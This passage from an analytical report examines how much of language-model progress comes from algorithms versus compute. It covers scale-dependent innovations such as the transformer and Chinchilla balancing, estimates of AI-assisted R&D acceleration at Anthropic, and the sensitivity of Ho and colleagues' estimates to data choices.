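These savings don't multiply. When the team reverted four components at once to approximate a 2017 transformer, multiplying the individual gains predicted a 3.55-fold difference, but they measured only 1.33-fold. When they included the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the predicted difference was 21.7-fold and the measured one was 7.9-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The old engine would do worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test exaggerates what the new engine contributed. Estimating total progress by multiplying gains from separate papers risks the same error.

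The 7.9 is itself a little soft. It comes from curves fitted to many models, and reading the individual training runs instead gives 5.9.

Some advances are hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues used published estimates for them: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the gains from their own experiments gives a 76-fold gain, about 1/290 of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. Gundlach and colleagues think the gain could be only 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold they expect from a decade of Moore's law.

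### A gap that grows with compute

To find the missing factor, they trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size on the same web text, with up to 20.5 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. They then fitted this curve to the best results at each level of compute:

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, 1.9 is their estimate of the floor, and α describes how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks.

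| Model | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| 2017-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The LSTM's disadvantage grows with compute because its α is lower than the transformers'. Setting the two curves equal shows that the compute an LSTM needs to match a 2017-style transformer rises as the transformer's compute to the power 0.089/0.067, or 1.33. Each time the transformer gets 10 times more compute, the LSTM needs 21 times more to match it, so its disadvantage roughly doubles. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. At the compute levels of 2017, Gundlach and colleagues put the gap at about 77-fold.

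The two transformers have nearly the same α, so the post-2017 changes the team tested help small and large models about equally. Replacing AdamW with SGD also made little difference to the slope.

This seems to contradict Ho and colleagues, who tested whether algorithms improved the exponents and found a negligible effect. But their formula only let the exponents change gradually from year to year, so they could easily have missed a single jump around 2017, when the field switched architectures.

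The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most of any increase in compute (C) on model size, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens only as C^0.27. The Chinchilla researchers found in 2022 that the two should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla scaling law holds and calculated how much efficiency a developer would lose by following Kaplan's rule. By their formula, the loss is about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and 46-fold at 10^25.

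Developers may never have fully made the mistake that the largest of these figures describes. Google trained PaLM with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula implies a 26-fold loss at that scale, while Ho and colleagues' published estimate for a model of that size was only 1.6-fold. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which rule most developers were using.

### The reconstruction for 2023

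They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023, and added up the gains since the LSTM.

| Source of the gain | Compute-equivalent gain | Share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla balancing | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

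The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the total. The last group is the 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts models and the 1.33-fold gain from the tested changes since 2017. The team left better data and tokenisation out of this total because it considered the estimates for them too uncertain.

The first version of the study gave a total of 6,930-fold, and the team's online summary, *[Linkpost] On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the scale-dependent share at 91%, though for 2025 compute levels rather than 2023. The ICML abstract by Gundlach and colleagues still gives the 6,930-fold total. The revision halved the total but changed the share by only a few percentage points, which suggests that the share is the more stable result.

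A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.1-fold a year, or a doubling every 11 months. The 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times as large. Data, tokenisation, many small innovations or a slightly different exponent for the LSTM could account for the difference.

### How much the share of compute could change

A rough calculation, which appears in neither study, shows what is at stake. In the stylised account by Ho and colleagues, compute grew a million-fold and algorithms contributed 22,000-fold, so compute's share was 58%. Suppose that the 1,300-fold gain from the two scale-dependent changes (352 × 3.7) belongs to compute instead. Algorithms are left with about 17-fold, compute gets 1.3 billion-fold, and the log-share formula gives:

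ln(1.3 billion) / (ln(1.3 billion) + ln(17)) = 21.0 / (21.0 + 2.8) = 88%

This does not estimate compute's real share, because the two gains were measured differently. The 1,300-fold gain comes from tiny models trained on one web dataset and compared with a plain LSTM, while the 22,000-fold gain comes from a yearly trend across published models tested on other text. Nobody knows how much of the 22,000-fold gain the 1,300-fold gain explains. Ho and colleagues' own estimate for the transformer was less than 10-fold, partly because they compared it with all the other models in their sample, including improved recurrent networks, and partly because their time trend already included some of the progress.

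Crediting compute with the whole 1,300-fold gain is also too generous, because more compute without the transformer would have produced none of it. The fitted curves suggest that a well-balanced transformer was already about 14 times as efficient as an LSTM at 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP, one-millionth of the 2023 level. That advantage then grew about 93-fold as compute grew a million-fold. Only this growth required both the transformer and more compute, and how it is divided between them depends on which change is made first, as with the loss curve at the start.

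| Treatment of the 1,300-fold gain | Compute's share | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute rises first, so algorithms get all of it | 58% | 42% |
| Shapley average of both orders | 68% | 32% |
| Algorithms change first, so compute gets the 93-fold growth | 77% | 23% |
| Compute gets all of it | 88% | 12% |

No order of substitution gives 88%. The defensible range is 58 to 77%, which is still wide. The measurements are the same in every row, so the range comes entirely from a bookkeeping choice. The calculation shows that the split is sensitive to this choice and that better data would not remove the sensitivity.

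### Reference dependence

Scale-dependent innovations cause a further problem, which Gundlach and colleagues call reference dependence. Suppose a developer trains a new mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using the same methods but more compute each time. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. But it doesn't grow when measured against dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, because the new models are always twice as efficient as those.

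Both measurements are correct. The first rises only because compute rises and the LSTM is a worse choice at larger scales. The LSTM's gap slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, and Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1-fold a year in the compute of notable models. Together, these rates make the first measurement grow by roughly 60 to 70% a year without any new ideas.

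Some innovations help more at some scales than at others, so a yearly rate of algorithmic progress means little unless it is clear what the models are compared with. A fast historical rate measured against an old design is also weak evidence of recent efficiency gains over last year's models, and most forecasts need the rate of those gains.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain might come from scaling up a handful of such changes. Davidson argues that the problem is smaller for a company that compares each model with the one before. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the gain looks 3.3-fold. At the 2025 scale, the old methods might have needed only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the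 2026 methods, a 2.5-fold gain. The difference between the two figures is the part of the gain that depends on the extra compute. It shrinks further if the company measures every few months, as Davidson guesses companies do, because compute grows less between measurements.

A chain of short comparisons works well for measuring recent progress inside a company, but for the historical record it is another convention. It would credit the transformer with its advantage when developers adopted it, about 77-fold on the figures for 2017, and count everything it gained afterwards as compute. That rule is reasonable, and it would give algorithms a smaller contribution than a single comparison between 2012 and 2023.

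### Innovations that need compute and those that don't

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already sorted innovations in a similar way. They call an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts at low compute but helps a lot at high compute. They class the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and several variants of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer relates each word to the others) as compute-dependent.

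Gundlach and colleagues tested some of these methods on small versions of GPT-2. Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave a gain of about 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent methods they tried made the smaller model worse and were roughly neutral in the larger one, which fits the classification but is far from showing a large benefit at scale. They describe FlashAttention as saving time and energy without changing the number of operations, so whether it belongs in the 3.5-fold gain depends on whether "compute" means operations or hours on a chip.

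For the transformer, Sanderson and colleagues relied on the original translation results from 2017. The best earlier English-to-French system had used 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, and the basic transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18, about 23 times less. A larger transformer matched an older system that had used 52 times more compute. That older system was an ensemble, which combines several separately trained models and so needs a lot of compute to reach a given score. The resulting range of 20- to 50-fold is somewhat below the 77-fold gap that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for the same period. The two estimates of the transformer's value at that scale are fairly close, given how different the methods are.

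Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2-fold gain, while Sanderson and colleagues estimate a 7-fold gain and expect the largest benefits above 10^23 FLOP. A commenter on the linkpost argued that most published comparisons understate the gain because few use the optimal amount of data for each type of model, which differs between mixture-of-experts and dense models at the same compute. Counting even the 2-fold gain as scale-dependent would raise the scale-dependent share in the reconstruction from 88% to about 97%.

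Josephson (2025), a member of the Chicago team, went further in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, putting the compute-dependent share of all historical gains at "perhaps ~99%". That figure seems to come from comparing the multiples directly. On a logarithmic scale, the 50-fold gain from the transformer and the 7-fold gain from mixture-of-experts models would make up 82% of the total, and the 3.5-fold gain would make up the rest. Josephson cautions that the test model had about 165 million parameters and that the team sorted the innovations mainly by reading the literature rather than by testing each one at several scales.

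### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Gundlach and colleagues have better measurements than this, but they extrapolate far beyond them. Their largest transformer took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, by the usual approximation, so their reconstruction for 2023 extends the transformer curve by nearly five orders of magnitude. The LSTM curve has to extend further, because an LSTM with a 1,300-fold disadvantage would need 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is more than 100 million times the compute of the largest LSTM in the study, and nearly as much as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.

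Over such a distance, small errors in the exponent greatly change the result. The team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction. When it held the LSTM's measured performance at 10^16 FLOP fixed and changed only the slope beyond it, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When it held the coefficient A fixed instead, the gain ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The first test is fairer, because the second also changes the predicted losses where the team has real measurements. But even the first range extends well past 22,000-fold, so the reconstruction's closeness to the older estimate is weak evidence for either. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain in every version. Varying the assumed floor of the loss from 1.6 to 2.2 had much less effect.

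The reported margin of error on the LSTM's exponent is only 0.001, far smaller than the 25% change in the gap. But that margin covers only random scatter around the curve. The more serious worry is that the LSTMs were not as good as they could have been. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate for each architecture and checked that two-layer LSTMs did worse than the single-layer ones they used, but they leave open the possibility that some untried combination of settings would narrow the gap or change its slope. Something similar happened with the update rule SGD, which researchers long considered unsuitable for transformers until others found settings that made it perform nearly as well as newer rules.

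Two features of the set-up could also bias the comparison in opposite directions. The LSTM could learn from links across only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer worked with passages of 128, which may have put the LSTM at a disadvantage. But 128 tokens is very short by modern standards, and transformers are particularly good at using long passages, so the test may have understated their advantage.

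The team did not test the effect of training data, which also influences the exponents. Its transformer exponent of 0.093 agrees with a replication study that used the same tokeniser and similar text and found values between 0.092 and 0.106. The Chinchilla team, which used different text and a different tokeniser, got 0.154. If better datasets make the curve steeper, some of the scale dependence comes from data rather than architecture, which the experiments can't detect.

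Mertens and colleagues found much more shared progress among larger models than among smaller ones, which is modest independent support for scale dependence in general. Innovations that help mainly at scale would explain the difference, but errors in the compute estimates could explain it too.

The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute is fairly strong, since the gap widened within the range the team measured, but there is only weak evidence for any specific estimate of that advantage at 2023 scale.

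### The compute that research uses

Readers of the image-recognition study had already objected that researchers need compute to find better algorithms. The objection applies even to an innovation that helps equally at every scale, so it is different from scale dependence, where compute makes a known method more valuable.

Those readers disagreed about whether small experiments are enough. Josephson describes Davidson's argument that they may be, since algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford frontier-sized runs. Scale dependence suggests otherwise, because a method that looks useless in a small test may be one of the most valuable at full size.

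In November 2026 this became a dispute about specific estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work, access to internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI systems helping with the research.

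The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

The usual two-way split counts any acceleration without extra training compute entirely as algorithmic progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much algorithmic progress would have to speed up. If effective compute grows at the rate c + a, with c from training compute and a from algorithms, doubling that rate with c fixed requires multiplying a by 2 + c/a. Cotra estimates this factor at 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to a compute share of one-third to one-half before the acceleration. She widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty in METR's findings.

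Cotra then asks how much more productive the researchers must have become. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute stays fixed, progress rises only with the square root of labour. Algorithms improving two to three times faster would then require four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra thinks the true figure may be about ten times, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

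Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the idea that experiment compute stayed the same. A company whose researchers suddenly produce several times as many ideas has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test those ideas on. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes labour K times more productive and the company raises research compute K-fold to match, progress also rises K-fold. In logarithms, labour accounts for 55% of that rise and compute for 45%. Applying this split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI gives 44% for AI and 36% for research compute, with METR's other 20% unexplained. METR's finding about training compute is consistent with this because it concerns the runs that produce the models, not the experiments that precede them.

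The argument depends on Anthropic's incentives. Tadepalli assumes that each additional unit of research compute costs the same as the last, although a company short of chips has to take them from training or from paying customers. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written digest of the post, Tadepalli calculates that AI could be credited with the full 80% only if the cost of each additional unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. The digest also reports that one researcher METR interviewed felt limited by ideas and compute but no longer by code. That fits Tadepalli's account, but being short of compute doesn't show that the researcher had been given more of it.

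Spending figures don't show whether growth in research compute has sped up progress. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but that spending includes the cost of serving customers. And if ideas do get harder to find, research compute must grow somewhat just to maintain the old pace of progress, so only growth beyond the earlier trend could explain an acceleration.

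Both sides may also be wrong about the cause. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speed-up in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, and that Anthropic's came only in late 2025. Anthropic may have scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. The gain would then come from a known method that takes a lot of compute. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but believes that AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued. Anthropic had METR redact METR's reasons for that belief, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% against either alternative.

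## How the choice of benchmarks and models shapes the language-model estimate

Estimates of algorithmic progress in language models depend partly on which text the models are tested on and which models are included. Ho and colleagues took most of their data from other researchers, who had prepared text, trained models and measured perplexity in different ways. To see how much such choices mattered, they changed several of them and refitted their formula. Adjusting for vocabulary hardly affects the result. But changing how the formula counts text that a model reads many times, which also changes which models can be used, can lower compute's share of the growth in effective compute from half to about a third.

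### Why Wikipedia and Penn Treebank

A study of progress from 2012 to 2023 needs a test that researchers used throughout those years. Few tests qualify because, as Epoch AI points out, models soon reach the top scores on most benchmarks. Perplexity doesn't have this problem, and researchers had reported it for years on the same three collections of text. It also fits easily into a scaling law because the loss in the formula is the natural logarithm of perplexity.

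Penn Treebank consists of news articles, and WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 consist of Wikipedia articles. Each has separate training and test text. The training text is about 1 million words for Penn Treebank, 2 million for WikiText-2 and 103 million for WikiText-103. The two WikiText benchmarks share the same test articles, so the three benchmarks provide only two different tests.

Low perplexity on these tests means that a model predicts edited English prose well, but it is much weaker evidence of skill at programming, mathematics or following instructions. Post-training can make a model much better at such tasks, and an estimate based on perplexity before post-training leaves out those gains. The omission matters little for models released before 2023, but it makes the estimate a poor guide to progress since then.

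Researchers also competed for low perplexity on these particular texts, as they competed for accuracy on ImageNet. Some of what they learned may not help with other text, in which case the estimate overstates algorithmic progress. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks tuning to benchmarks justifies only slightly more scepticism about fast progress in general, because models generalise to some extent.

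The sampled models are small compared with frontier models. About 80% of those with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2,000 times the upper figure. In this range, Ho and colleagues found it hard to distinguish OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, in which loss falls slowly with compute, from the Chinchilla law, in which it falls faster. That may be why their exponent for data is only about 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) offers another possible reason. Developers choose how much data to use partly based on how good their methods are, which can bias the estimate in either direction.

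### From 410 models to 231

Ho and colleagues collected about 410 models from 226 papers, and they themselves measured the perplexity of 25 models. When a paper described several models, they kept those that used a different benchmark, had a drastically different size or used a significantly different method. From papers with ten or more models, they took mainly the ones with the lowest perplexity, so the dataset favours each paper's best results over its weaker baselines. This would distort the estimated rate of progress only if the gap between best and typical results changed over the years.

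A model also needed a publication date, a parameter count and a dataset size. Where a paper didn't state the parameter count, the team worked it out from the network's design or took it from other papers. The data before 2017 are sparse, so the early part of the trend depends on few models.

The paper's model counts are inconsistent. According to the main text, about 60% of the models were usable, which left around 231, but according to an appendix, 370 had enough information. The team then kept at most three models per paper so that a few papers with many models wouldn't dominate. This removed about 50 models according to the main text and about 35 according to another appendix.

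The count of 231 models was probably made after the cap was applied, because the analysis of the transformer uses 103 transformers and 127 other models. If the cap came later, only about 180 to 195 models would remain. Subtracting the 35 to 50 models that the cap removes from 370 leaves 320 to 335, which is still about 90 to 100 too many. Other exclusions may explain the difference, but Ho and colleagues don't report how many models each one removed. The difference matters because dropping about 100 models can change the estimate substantially, as the refits below show.

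There is a good statistical reason for the cap itself. Meta's OPT paper supplied 14 models trained in much the same way. If one of them does better than the formula predicts, the others probably do too, so they aren't independent evidence. Ho and colleagues estimate a correlation of about 0.45 between the errors of models from the same paper. At that correlation, 14 models provide about as much information on their shared efficiency as two independent models would, and three provide about as much as 1.6 would.

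However, models that share a recipe but differ in size provide the clearest evidence of the effect of scale. The Rosetta Stone study used such families to estimate the effect of compute. Capping the number of models at three per paper discards some of this evidence, so the formula's estimate of the effect of scale depends more on models that also differ in other ways.

### Five kinds of model that the study leaves out

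The team excluded five kinds of model because they probably scale differently. Some also change the best balance between parameters and data. The last column gives the likely direction of each effect, which is an inference rather than a published result.

| Kind of model | How it works | Likely effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Looks up related passages in a store of text while predicting | Algorithmic progress looks slower |
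| Compression or pruning | Cuts a trained network down to a smaller one | Algorithmic progress looks slower |
| Distillation | Trains a small network to imitate a larger one | Algorithmic progress looks slower |
| Architecture search | Uses a program to try out many network designs | Depends on when the models came out |
| Cache | Raises the probability of words that appeared recently in the test text | Depends on when the models came out |

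Retrieval lets a model predict well with fewer parameters, because the model can look up facts instead of storing them. If the estimate included such models, it would probably attribute more progress to algorithms, especially in later years. Part of that increase would be correct, but part would arise because the formula has no term for the size of the database or the compute used to search it.

The case for leaving out pruned and distilled models, such as Nvidia's Minitron, is stronger because the formula would miss the compute used to train the larger models behind them. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. If counted as ordinary progress, this one model would represent a 33-fold gain in efficiency, or three and a half years of progress at the preprint's rate.

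Architecture search also uses compute that is easy to overlook, since the program may train many networks before it finds a good one. Researchers applied both search and caches to these benchmarks in the second half of the 2010s, in the middle of the period. Adding back the models that used them would make the middle years look better, which could make measured progress faster before those years and slower afterwards. The overall estimate could therefore rise or fall.

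Most of the exclusions whose effect has a reasonably clear direction therefore shift credit from algorithms to compute. Ho and colleagues don't report an estimate with the excluded models restored, so the size of the effect is unknown. Restoring the pruned and distilled models would make the estimate worse unless it also counted the compute of the larger models they were derived from.

### Differences in how researchers measured perplexity

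Perplexity figures are comparable only if researchers divided the text into tokens, cleaned it and presented it to the model in the same way. Vocabulary is the clearest example. Older models usually predicted whole words, while newer ones predict pieces of words. If a model has a total loss of 400 on a 100-word passage, its loss per word is 4.0 and its perplexity is 55. If a model with a different vocabulary splits the same passage into 130 pieces and has the same total loss, its loss per piece is 3.1 and its perplexity is 22, even though it predicts the passage equally well.

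Some researchers convert their results back to whole words, but Ho and colleagues often lacked the details to check how each paper had measured perplexity. They collected estimates of how much several differences in measurement can matter. The last column of the table gives each estimate in years of algorithmic progress, based on their finding that a year of progress lowers perplexity by around 10%.

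| Difference | Change in perplexity | Equivalent in algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of words instead of whole words | About 30% lower | 3.4 years |
| Wikipedia and other high-quality text in the training data | 32% lower (8.27 to 5.59) | 3.7 years |
| Undoing odd formatting in the test text | About 10% lower | 1 year |
| Longer stride | About 10% higher | 0.9 years |

The 30% comes from an experiment that kept an LSTM's design fixed. Ho and colleagues expect this difference to appear in their data as a one-time drop in perplexity around the first GPT model, which would exaggerate algorithmic progress.

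In a 1.3-billion-parameter reimplementation of GPT-3, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources lowered perplexity on WikiText by a third, with the amount of training text held fixed. Early models in the sample were often trained only on the benchmark's own training text, which closely resembles its test text. Some of the first models trained on large web datasets, such as GPT-2, did worse than they could have because their data left out Wikipedia. Later datasets usually included Wikipedia again, and the formula may count the resulting recovery in performance as better algorithms.

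WikiText's formatting caused the third difference. Its creators had separated punctuation from words and made other changes, so it differs from the ordinary text on which some models are trained. OpenAI lowered GPT-2's perplexity by about 10% by reversing these changes. Letting a model adapt to the test text during the evaluation sometimes has a similarly large effect. Ho and colleagues expect both practices to add mostly noise to the estimate, although they would inflate it if they became more common over time.

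Stride has the opposite effect. A model can process only a limited passage at once, so researchers move a window along the test text, and the stride is how far the window moves each time. With a short stride, the model has plenty of earlier text to use in predicting each word. A longer stride takes less computing, but some words then have little text before them and are harder to predict. Researchers adopted longer strides as models grew, which makes the larger models look slightly worse than they are.

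Ho and colleagues argue that such differences don't undermine their result, since changes in average practice from one year to the next are unlikely to lower perplexity by 10%. This argument is convincing for gradual changes but less so for a one-time switch. If new vocabularies had lowered the perplexity of every model since 2018 by 30%, they would account for more than a third of the progress measured over nine years.

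The better defence is that most of the sampled models tested on the same benchmark have vocabularies of similar size, typically about 10,000 tokens for Penn Treebank, 22,000 for WikiText-2 and 268,000 for WikiText-103. The main formula also gives each benchmark its own constants, which account for differences between the benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues added a term for vocabulary size, the estimated doubling time fell only from 8.4 to 8.0 months.

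Ho and colleagues tested the effect of training data more directly in the published version. About 85% of the models were trained on a benchmark's training text but not its test text, and about 2% on neither. The remaining 13%, or about 30 models, were trained on the test text, which can make their predictions look better than they are. Fitting the formula only to the 85% gave a doubling time of 5.7 months, close to the 6.1 months for the whole sample, so leaked test text had little effect on this estimate.

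### Longer passages

A model predicts a word better when it can read more of the preceding text. The amount of text it can read, called its context length, grew considerably over the period. Ho and colleagues combined data on this growth with published measurements of how context length affects loss, including some from Meta's Llama 2 models. They found that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts may be 10 to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress.

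The formula has no term for context length, so the yearly trend includes this gain. Whether it belongs there depends partly on definition. Testing an existing model with longer passages only changes how it is measured. But long contexts became practical partly through better methods, such as FlashAttention, and Ho and colleagues treat them as one of the ways algorithms improved.

A rough calculation shows how much the decision could matter. Removing 10% of the yearly gain would lengthen the preprint's doubling time from 8.4 to 9.3 months, and removing 60% would lengthen it to 21 months. If compute doubles every six months, the rate that Ho and colleagues cite, compute's share would rise from 58% to between 61% and 78%. With the published doubling time of 6.1 months, compute's share would rise from 50% to between 53% and 72%.

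At the high end, compute would again be clearly the larger contributor, but that estimate depends on how quickly context lengths grew, which Ho and colleagues estimated only roughly. They also didn't refit the formula to include context, as they did for vocabulary. Of the measurement differences they discuss, context is therefore the most likely to change the answer.

### What happens when the analysis changes

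The next table lists the refits that concern the data. The published results differ from the preprint's because the team corrected errors in the dataset after the preprint. The shares are this report's own calculations, using the log-share formula and assuming that compute doubles every six months. A "pass" is one reading of the whole training dataset.

| Analysis | Preprint: doubling time | Compute's share | Published: doubling time | Compute's share |
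|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 8.4 months | 58% | 6.1 months | 50% |
| Adds a term for vocabulary size | 8.0 | 57% | 5.5 | 48% |
| Keeps all models from each paper and adjusts for their correlation | 8.1 | 57% | 4.5 | 43% |
| Counts tokens seen, drops models with unknown passes | 3.5 | 37% | 3.0 | 33% |
| Counts tokens seen, assumes one pass if unknown | 9.1 | 60% | 1.7 | 22% |
| Gives repeated tokens less weight, drops models with unknown passes | 5.7 | 49% | 3.4 | 36% |
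| Gives repeated tokens less weight, assumes one pass if unknown | 9.2 | 61% | 5.8 | 49% |

The vocabulary term changes compute's share by only one or two percentage points. Keeping all the models from each paper, instead of at most three, changes it by one point in the preprint but by about seven in the published version. Ho and colleagues describe the published result as consistent with their main estimate, given its wide margin of error, but the cap seems to matter more than it did in the preprint.

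None of the published refits in the table puts compute's share above one-half, partly because of how much compute is assumed to have grown. Assuming instead that compute grew 17 million-fold in nine years, as in the published chart, would raise each share in the last column by five to seven percentage points.

Ho and colleagues also fitted the formula to just the models that weren't transformers, to see whether progress looked different without the period's best-known innovation. The preprint gives a doubling time of 8.8 months, with an interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time means that efficiency fell. The published version gives only an interval, from −11.7 to 8.0 months. This check left out about half the models, and its results are too noisy to show whether progress outside the transformer was fast, slow or absent. The similarity between 8.8 and 8.4 months is therefore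 no evidence that the transformer made little difference.

### Counting text that a model reads many times

The largest changes in the table come from D, the amount of training data. In the main formula, D is the size of the dataset, regardless of how many times the model is trained on it. For a recent model trained on most of its text only once, D is nearly equal to the number of tokens processed. For older models, D can be far smaller than that number, because the benchmarks' training sets were small and some researchers trained for 100 to 1,000 passes. For example, a model trained for 500 passes over Penn Treebank's 1 million words processes 500 million words, but D is still 1 million.

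Counting tokens seen makes the older models' data look much larger, so in the formula, growth in data explains less of the improvement and the passage of time explains more. This is probably part of why this definition gave a doubling time of only 3.5 months in the preprint.

Counting tokens seen has one clear advantage for dividing progress between compute and algorithms, which is that training compute depends on how many tokens a model processes. The usual approximation of training compute, six times parameters times tokens, works only if the token count includes repeated passes.

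Ho and colleagues point out the disadvantage: training on the same text again is less useful than training on new text, especially after about four passes. They think a definition that gives repeated text less weight is feasible, but chose dataset size for simplicity. The compromise is the most reasonable of the three definitions, since it counts repetition without treating the 500th pass as equal to the first. It still gives two quite different estimates in the published version, 3.4 months if models with an unknown number of passes are excluded and 5.8 months if the team assumes that those models were trained on their data once.

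The difference between those answers seems to come mainly from the sample rather than the definition. Dropping models with an unknown number of passes over the training data removes around 100 of the 231. When the team kept them and gave repeated text less weight, the estimate stayed close to the main one in both versions (9.2 months against 8.4, and 5.8 against 6.1). The comparison isn't clean, however, because the team assumed one pass for those models, which brings back the original definition for them.

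The published estimate of 1.7 months deserves the least weight. It treats every pass over the training data as equally valuable and assumes a single pass where the number is unknown, so a model that trained for hundreds of passes can appear to have used hundreds of times less data than a similar one. Ho and colleagues suspect that the single-pass assumption is poor under this definition, and the interval around the estimate includes the possibility of no progress. The other estimates are harder to dismiss. If it is better to use the smaller sample of models with a known number of passes, algorithms contributed about two-thirds of the growth in effective compute.

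### Corrections to the data

Correcting the dataset cut the main estimate of the doubling time by 2.3 months, more than the adjustments for vocabulary or correlation, which changed it by at most 1.6 months in either version. The estimate that counts tokens seen and assumes one pass fell much further, from 9.1 to 1.7 months. Ho and colleagues don't list the corrections, but both versions report the same numbers of models, so the team probably changed existing entries rather than adding new ones.

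Epoch AI keeps the code for the study in a public repository, so others can refit the formula. Whitfill found a bug in the code that, according to Epoch AI, didn't change the numbers very much. Ho has since recalculated the margin of error with updated data. The margin is now wider, but Ho kept the central estimate of a threefold gain each year.

### Matching a single model

Ho and colleagues' comparisons with single reference models do not use the formula or its definition of data. The table gives the halving time of the compute needed to match each model.

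| Reference model | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 14.9 months | 11.7 months |
| GPT-2 | 5.9 months | Not included |
| Gopher, a large DeepMind model from 2021 | 6.9 months | Not included |
| ALiBi | Not included | 16.6 months |

In the preprint, these halving times correspond to yearly efficiency gains of 1.7-fold for Megatron-LM, 4.1-fold for GPT-2 and 3.3-fold for Gopher. If compute doubles every six months, compute's share is 71% with Megatron-LM as the reference, 50% with GPT-2 and 53% with Gopher. Both versions also describe the saving as 5- to 100-fold "per year", which must be a mistake, because savings that large would mean halving times of two to five months. The figures probably refer to the whole period from 2019 to 2023.

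The gap between Megatron-LM and GPT-2 is more likely to come from GPT-2's training data, which left out Wikipedia, than from a difference in algorithmic progress. Both models date from 2019, and the perplexities that counted as a match overlap (about 16 to 19 for GPT-2 and 18 to 21 for Megatron-LM). Later models trained on Wikipedia could match GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles with much less compute, even if their algorithms were no better. Llama 3.1 and Grok 3 posed a similar problem in the catch-up analysis, as they were also easy to match given how much compute they used.

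A model trained only on WikiText's own training text has a similar advantage over a general-purpose model. It can reach the same perplexity with less compute because it learns only that kind of text. Comparisons can therefore overstate progress when the reference model is general-purpose and the later models specialise in the benchmark.

The two comparisons in the published version agree more closely, but they aren't independent. ALiBi is both the reference for one and a match for Megatron-LM in the other, and at least two later models, Infinity-former and B2T connection, appear in both. The slower pace they suggest therefore depends on a handful of models.

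## How the shares change with the period and the pair of models

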